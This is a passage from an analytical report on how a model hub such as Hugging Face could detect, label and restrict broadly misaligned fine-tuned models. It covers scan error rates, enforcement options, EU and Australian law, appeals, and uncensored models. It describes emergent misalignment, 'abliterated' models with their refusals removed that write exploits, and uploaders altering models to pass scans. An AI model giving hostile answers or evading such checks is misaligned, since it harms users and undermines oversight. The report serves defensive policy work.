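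A scan that is right in only one of every five flags is still useful if a flag only leads to an evaluation. Giving all 2,481 flagged models the 70-minute evaluation would take one accelerator about 120 days, while evaluating all 100,000 models would take 13 years. With 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, the hub could expect one true flag and four false ones daily.

The hub could also set its cut-off by how many models it can evaluate. If it can evaluate 1,000 a month, it can take the 1,000 with the highest scores. This limits the work no matter how badly the scores are calibrated.

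### How well the study supports a 2% false positive rate

All five of the study's false alarms came from early checkpoints of runs that later became dangerous. The false alarm rate was 5.3% among the 95 safe early checkpoints from such runs and zero among the 156 checkpoints from runs that stayed safe. The published 2.0% is the rate for both groups combined.

Those 156 checkpoints came from 12 runs, all on the number sequences. If a scan flags none of 12 independent harmless models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 22%, since $0.78^{12}\approx0.05$. At 22%, the hub in the example would get nearly 22,000 false flags, and about one flag in 46 would be correct. Checking the flagged models would still take less than a quarter of the time needed to evaluate every model.

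The scan also raised no false alarms on the 12 finished derivatives trained on safe sports advice, and with 24 harmless runs the upper limit on the false-alarm rate falls to about 12%. But each set of 12 contains only four base models, each trained three times on samples from one dataset. Counting each pair of base model and dataset once leaves eight cases and an upper limit of about 31%. A hub would need to scan about 600 varied harmless derivatives without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

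A derivative trained on harmless data may still be misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues included school mathematics as a safe control, yet nine of the Mistral checkpoints trained on it had misalignment rates above 6%. Some of these rates may be measurement noise, but a calibration set still needs graded answers from the models it treats as harmless.

The fix for false alarms on long harmless runs, which adds the number of training steps as an input to the alarm, is also sensitive to the hub's choice of cut-off. The alarm outputs the probability that a model is dangerous, and the reported results use a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 raises false alarms on Qwen's long harmless runs from zero to 25%. Raising it to 0.6 makes the alarm miss 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, up from none. A hub with thousands of uploaders would be unlikely to find such a narrow range by chance.

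The scan may also perform worse on a hub because of the mix of models there. In Han and Takahashi's count, fine-tunes outnumber adapters for every base model in the table, by 234 to 10 for Qwen3 1.7B. Some of these fine-tunes will be merged adapters, but if all of them were full fine-tunes, a scan calibrated on LoRA would miss about 22% of the dangerous ones, or 108 of the 500 in the example instead of 9. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original release, and the trait-space study gives no error rates for measuring such models against that release.

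Uncensored models could roughly double the 1,990 false flags if the scan flagged every one of them and none was broadly misaligned. Stokel-Walker's count of more than 6,500 such models equals about 2% of the combined Qwen, Google and Meta derivatives.

### Fine-tunes that people actually uploaded

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested models from the hub. They started with 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain words related to fine-tuning or safety. A language model then read the cards and found that only 362 named the training dataset and only 147 described anything about safety. The researchers picked a varied set of the best-documented models, and did the same for two larger base models.

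They ended up comparing 20 models with their official chat versions on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. One of the 20 was Meta's own Llama 3.2 1B from before its chat training.

The eight Llama 3.2 1B models lost an average of 4.9 points out of 100 on harmful requests and 9.5 on general ability. Excluding Meta's pretrained model, the average loss on harmful requests was 3.1 points. The four Qwen3 1.7B models were slightly safer than the original on harmful requests but scored 20.1 points worse for refusing harmless ones. Fine-tuning had evidently made most of these models worse at something, often something other than safety.

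The model cards were a poor guide to which models had become less safe. A Llama model trained on a content-safety dataset scored 14.2 points worse on harmful requests, while one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points worse. The test setup may partly explain this, because every model received the same system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which could hide problems that users would see without it. The grading was also unreliable. All three judge models agreed on only about 22% of the answers when the researchers checked them on patched versions of these derivatives.

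The study also includes something close to a direction test on real uploads. Han and Takahashi extracted a refusal direction from each derivative and computed its cosine with the base model's. Among the Llama 3.2 1B models, the cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. It was a poor guide to how much worse a model had become, with a rank correlation no stronger than about 0.3 across all 20 models. A Qwen coding model with a cosine of 0.97 had an overall score 13.8 points below its base, while a Llama coding model with a cosine of 0.41 had lost 1.2 points.

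This shows how much public fine-tunes of one base can differ internally for reasons that have little to do with safety. It doesn't show that a misalignment scan would fail, because a refusal direction isn't a misalignment direction, and half the weight in the overall score goes to general ability and refusal of harmless requests. For several models, a different choice of layer or token positions also changed the cosine by about 0.5. The harmless models in the trait-space study were much more alike than these public fine-tunes, so a hub's threshold would have to allow for more variation than that study found among them.

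### Measuring how common misalignment is

None of the 15 benchmarks tests for hostile or reckless answers to ordinary questions, so a broadly misaligned model could do well on all of them. Even with such a test, a sample of 20 models chosen for their documentation couldn't show how common the problem is. Nobody appears to have measured the prevalence of broad misalignment among public derivatives, so the true figure could be well above or well below the 0.5% in the example.

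A first estimate of prevalence would be inexpensive, taking one accelerator about a month. If a hub drew 600 derivatives at random, gave each the 70-minute evaluation and found none misaligned, it could be about 95% confident that the prevalence was below 0.5%. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points would take around 4,800 models. Either estimate would count only misalignment that the evaluation questions bring out.

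The hub would have to sample many more models than it could use. Aharon and colleagues extended their random audit of adapters to other model sizes and families, and at most 15% passed in any group. Mismatched bases, the main problem in the first audit, affected 43% to 96% of the adapters that loaded. The hub could match most of these to the right base, but it would need to report how many uploads it dropped, in case broken or badly labelled uploads are also more likely to be misaligned.

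## What hubs do with a flagged model

No hub appears to have published a rule for uploads that a reviewer has confirmed give misaligned answers. The closest guide is Hugging Face's content policy, which covers models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the site). ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the policy's list of measures in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Staff can ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the content, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, remove or disable access to the content, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the account. The list is open-ended, so the hub could also add a note to the page or limit who can download the files.

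### From a note to a closed account

| Measure | What changes for a downloader | What copies undo |
|---|---|---|
| Note on the model page | They can read a warning and the evidence for it | A reposted file comes without the note |
| Audience label | They have to click through a warning to see the page | A copy has no label unless someone adds one |
| Lower visibility | The model is harder to find, but anyone with the link can still get it | Each copy has its own place in the listings |
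| Gated access | They have to accept conditions or wait for approval | One approved person can repost the files without the gate |
| Disabled downloads | They can read the page but can't get the files | Earlier downloads and reposted copies still work |
| Removal | The page and files are both gone | Earlier downloads and reposted copies still work, and their users can no longer look up what was wrong |
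| Action against the account | They may lose access to all of the uploader's models, including harmless ones | Other people's copies stay up, and the uploader may open a new account |

The weaker measures reach only people who open the model's page. Hugging Face shows the audience label as a pop-up, which users can turn off in their settings, and people who download a model with a script may never open its page. A hub could reach more of them by putting the warning in a field that download software reads and displays.

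Nobody can recall an open model once its files are public, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public gives other users a permanent licence to copy and modify its contents, and closing an account doesn't delete their copies. The hub can find exact copies by their hashes. To find merges and quantized versions, it would have to check which base models they name and compare weights. It would then have to test each one, because a merge may no longer be misaligned.

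Disabling downloads usually seems better than removal, because the page can stay up and explain the problem to people who already have the model.

### What the content policy covers

Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what an upload contains or what its maker intended. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the rules ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A customer-service model that became misaligned by accident wasn't designed to do any of this. Even a model trained on insecure code may not break the rules, because code with a security hole isn't malware.

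One rule does depend on what a model can do. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) quotes a requirement that uploaders take steps to minimise the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A maker's good intentions alone wouldn't satisfy this rule. But it covers only those two kinds of material, so it wouldn't apply to a model merely because the model tends to give hostile or reckless answers.

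Hugging Face could still act against a misaligned model. It reserves the right to moderate new types of content as machine learning advances, and its terms allow it to remove anything it has a concern about, at its sole discretion. The terms also forbid misleading content, which might cover a page that still describes a model as safe after the hub has shown the uploader the model's misaligned answers. But an uploader can't tell from these terms which result would lead to which measure. A hub that scans for misalignment should publish a rule that states the behavioural test and the rate of misaligned answers that counts as a breach.

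Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, hasn't visibly changed the policy. ConductAtlas recorded no change between its captures of August 22 and October 21. Nvidia's announcement promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform, and DW quotes co-founder Clem Delangue as planning to keep it "independently neutral". An analysis in SiliconANGLE suggests watching whether the Hugging Face team keeps independent control over hub policy. That independence would matter for a misalignment scan because Nvidia has released more than 500 models on the site, so the hub would be labelling derivatives of both its owner's and competitors' models. This is a good reason to have an outsider check the thresholds.

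### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The documented cases show how Hugging Face enforces its rules in practice, though none concerns emergent misalignment. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". ("Abliterated" means that someone has edited a model's weights to remove its refusals.) Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions, and that other accounts still advertised models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed only one. It may have removed that model because of its advertised purpose, but that wouldn't explain why the other models advertised for cyberattacks were still available.

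A longer series of cases involves adapters that make image models produce sexual pictures of real people. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025), 404 Media reported that users had reposted models there after Civitai, another model-sharing site, deleted them. Users could get around a removal by searching for a copy by its file hash, which is also how a hub would trace copies. 404 Media also noted that Hugging Face had no explicit rule against models of real people, since such a model produces sexual images only if someone asks for them.

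That same month, the newsletter Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of adapters made for sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face removed some of them but had not banned the uploaders when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those accounts still seemed to be active, though with some or all of their content gone. It also found another user with more than a dozen adapters for fake nudes of political figures. These adapters broke an existing rule, and their filenames revealed their purpose. A misaligned language model usually has no filename that reveals its misalignment, so a hub that relied on users' reports would find even fewer of these models.

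Staff have also used milder measures. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee with the username no-mad flagged a Space after a private report about images in its gallery, but let the owner keep editing it. The owner could get the Space reinstated by removing the offending images or adding safeguards, then replying to the message. This approach would suit an uploader who didn't know their training data was bad.

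### Legal duties

European law would have more effect on how a hub restricts a misaligned model than on whether it must restrict one. Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report content they consider illegal. A model that sometimes recommends fraud probably isn't illegal in itself, so a report about one wouldn't normally oblige the hub to act.

If a hub restricts a model for breaking the hub's terms, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader a statement of reasons. This applies whether the hub removes the model, disables access to it, makes it less visible or suspends the uploader's account. The statement must give the facts and the rule the hub relied on, say whether it found the model by automated means, and explain how to contest the decision. A scan score alone would be a poor basis for a restriction, because the hub also needs a rule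 that the model broke. A plain note on the model's page probably falls outside Article 17, but a warning that users must click through to see the page might be covered.

Articles 20 and 21 add procedures for internal complaints and out-of-court disputes, but Article 19 exempts small companies from both. Article 23 requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. It would rarely apply here, for the same reason that Article 16 rarely would.

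The largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. The European Commission applied this threshold to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Nvidia puts Hugging Face's user count at 18 million worldwide, which suggests it is below the threshold, but the Act also counts visitors without an account.

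Regulators have so far concentrated on sexual images. The nonprofit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In July 2026, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

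The *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, has a separate category for a "model distribution platform", with its own measures and no requirement for a risk assessment. Hugging Face also added its rule on child exploitation and pro-terror material after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and doesn't enforce the rule, it risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. A regulator can therefore get a hub to adopt a rule about what models can produce, but none appears to have asked for a rule about broad misalignment.

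### What a flag can justify

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged model is misaligned, $B$ the harm that a measure prevents if it is, and $C$ the harm that the measure causes if the model is safe. The measure is worth taking if

$$pB>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{B}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If one flag in five is right, as in the earlier example, acting on flags is worthwhile only when the benefit of acting on a right one is more than four times the harm of acting on a wrong one. If one in fifty is right, the benefit has to be more than 49 times the harm.

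This calculation doesn't rule out removal, because someone could reasonably argue that a dangerous medical model does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful removal. But the hub can also test whether the flag is right. Suppose it samples 400 of the model's answers and treats 12 or more misaligned ones as confirmation. A model that gives misaligned answers 6% of the time would produce about 24, and would fall below 12 less than 1% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% would produce about two and would almost never reach 12. Since the test needs only 400 answers, it's hard to justify removing a model on a flag alone.

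Restricting a model also does less harm before people start using it. If a hub disables an established model, it can break software that other people depend on. Holding a new upload for an hour during the evaluation has little effect on the uploader, and nobody has made copies yet. A short hold could therefore be reasonable even when four flags in five are wrong, although the hub would probably have to give reasons for it under European law.

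A public note makes sense only if the hub can't test the model soon. It should be neutral and dated, for example: "An automated scan selected this model for further testing. Most models selected this way turn out to be safe." The hub should contact the uploader privately first. Hugging Face's reporting tool would be a bad way to deliver the message because reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

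Once an evaluation confirms the flag, the hub can publish the rate of misaligned answers, some examples and the version of the test. It can also stop recommending the model and ask the uploader to fix it. Disabling downloads seems justified if the uploader does nothing and still presents the model as safe, especially for uses such as medical advice. A severe result might justify disabling them sooner, while the hub waits for the uploader to respond.

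Before a hub removes a model or suspends an account, it needs evidence about the uploader, such as signs that they altered the model to pass the scan, because neither a score nor a set of bad answers shows intent. GitHub (2021) describes a similar approach for its code-hosting site. It takes the least restrictive action available and acts against a project before it acts against a whole account.

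### Research organisms

When researchers openly publish model organisms, labelling them clearly makes more sense than removing them. Nadaf ran experiments on published organisms, as did Zhou and Rodolà, and other people can check their results because the models are available. Removing every confirmed organism would also make a hub's own scan harder to calibrate.

Someone might use an organism without knowing what it is, perhaps after someone else has merged or quantized it and given it a new name. Its makers can reduce this risk by stating the base model, training data and measured rate of misaligned answers in the model card. The hub could add a standard research label, keep organisms out of its recommendations and copy the label to derivatives that still give misaligned answers. Gated access would prevent some accidental downloads but hinder automated replication, so it should be optional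 for ordinary organisms.

An uploader could call a harmful model "research" to keep it online, but anyone who reads the label still learns that the model is misaligned. The label shouldn't exempt a model from other rules, such as the ban on malware.

### Labels for uncensored models

Uncensored models are much more common than research organisms, and the number of abliterated ones on Hugging Face has grown about tenfold since 2024, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

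Defenders of uncensored models argue that removing refusals doesn't give a model bad aims. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for doing it, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers also want models that will help them reproduce attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that in July 2026 commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a break-in to its own systems. Refusals can therefore hinder security teams, but Hugging Face solved the problem with GLM 5.2, an ordinary open model, so the incident doesn't support uncensored models in particular.

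Critics worry more about how easily other people can get these models. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic got GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate test the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the restrictions themselves but thinks mass distribution makes it too easy. Andrew Arditi, whose work on refusal led to abliteration, says he feels "a bit torn".

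A label would help a company that picked an uncensored model without realising it. It would also help malicious users find these models, but only a little, because many already have names that identify them as uncensored. Labelling them "misaligned" would be a bigger problem, because a deployer may want a model that answers harmful questions but not one that volunteers harmful advice. The hub should use separate labels, such as "refusals removed" and "harmful answers to ordinary questions", and apply both only if it has tested the model for both. The existing audience tag doesn't make this distinction.

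### Appeals and rescans

Hugging Face accepts moderation complaints by email and promises to review them, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no deadline. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, and Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026). Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, so a hub couldn't settle an appeal just by running the scan again.

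When a hub finds that a model is misaligned, it should send the uploader the questions, the model's answers and the judge model's grades. The uploader might reply that the answers were fiction, that the hub used the wrong chat template or that the judge model graded them incorrectly. A person can check each of these claims, and a second judge model could regrade the disputed answers.

An uploader who accepts the finding may retrain the model and ask for another test. The hub should then repeat the behavioural evaluation, including prompts that resemble the original training data. Adding ordinary chat data, the obvious repair, can leave the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. A new activation scan on neutral prompts could also miss it.

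A scan result should apply to one version of the files. A Hugging Face repository keeps its revision history, so people may still be able to download the flagged version after the uploader replaces it. The hub could clear the new version and leave the warning on the old one. If an appeal shows that the original finding was wrong, the hub also has to withdraw any warning it copied to derivative models, whose owners may not know about the appeal.
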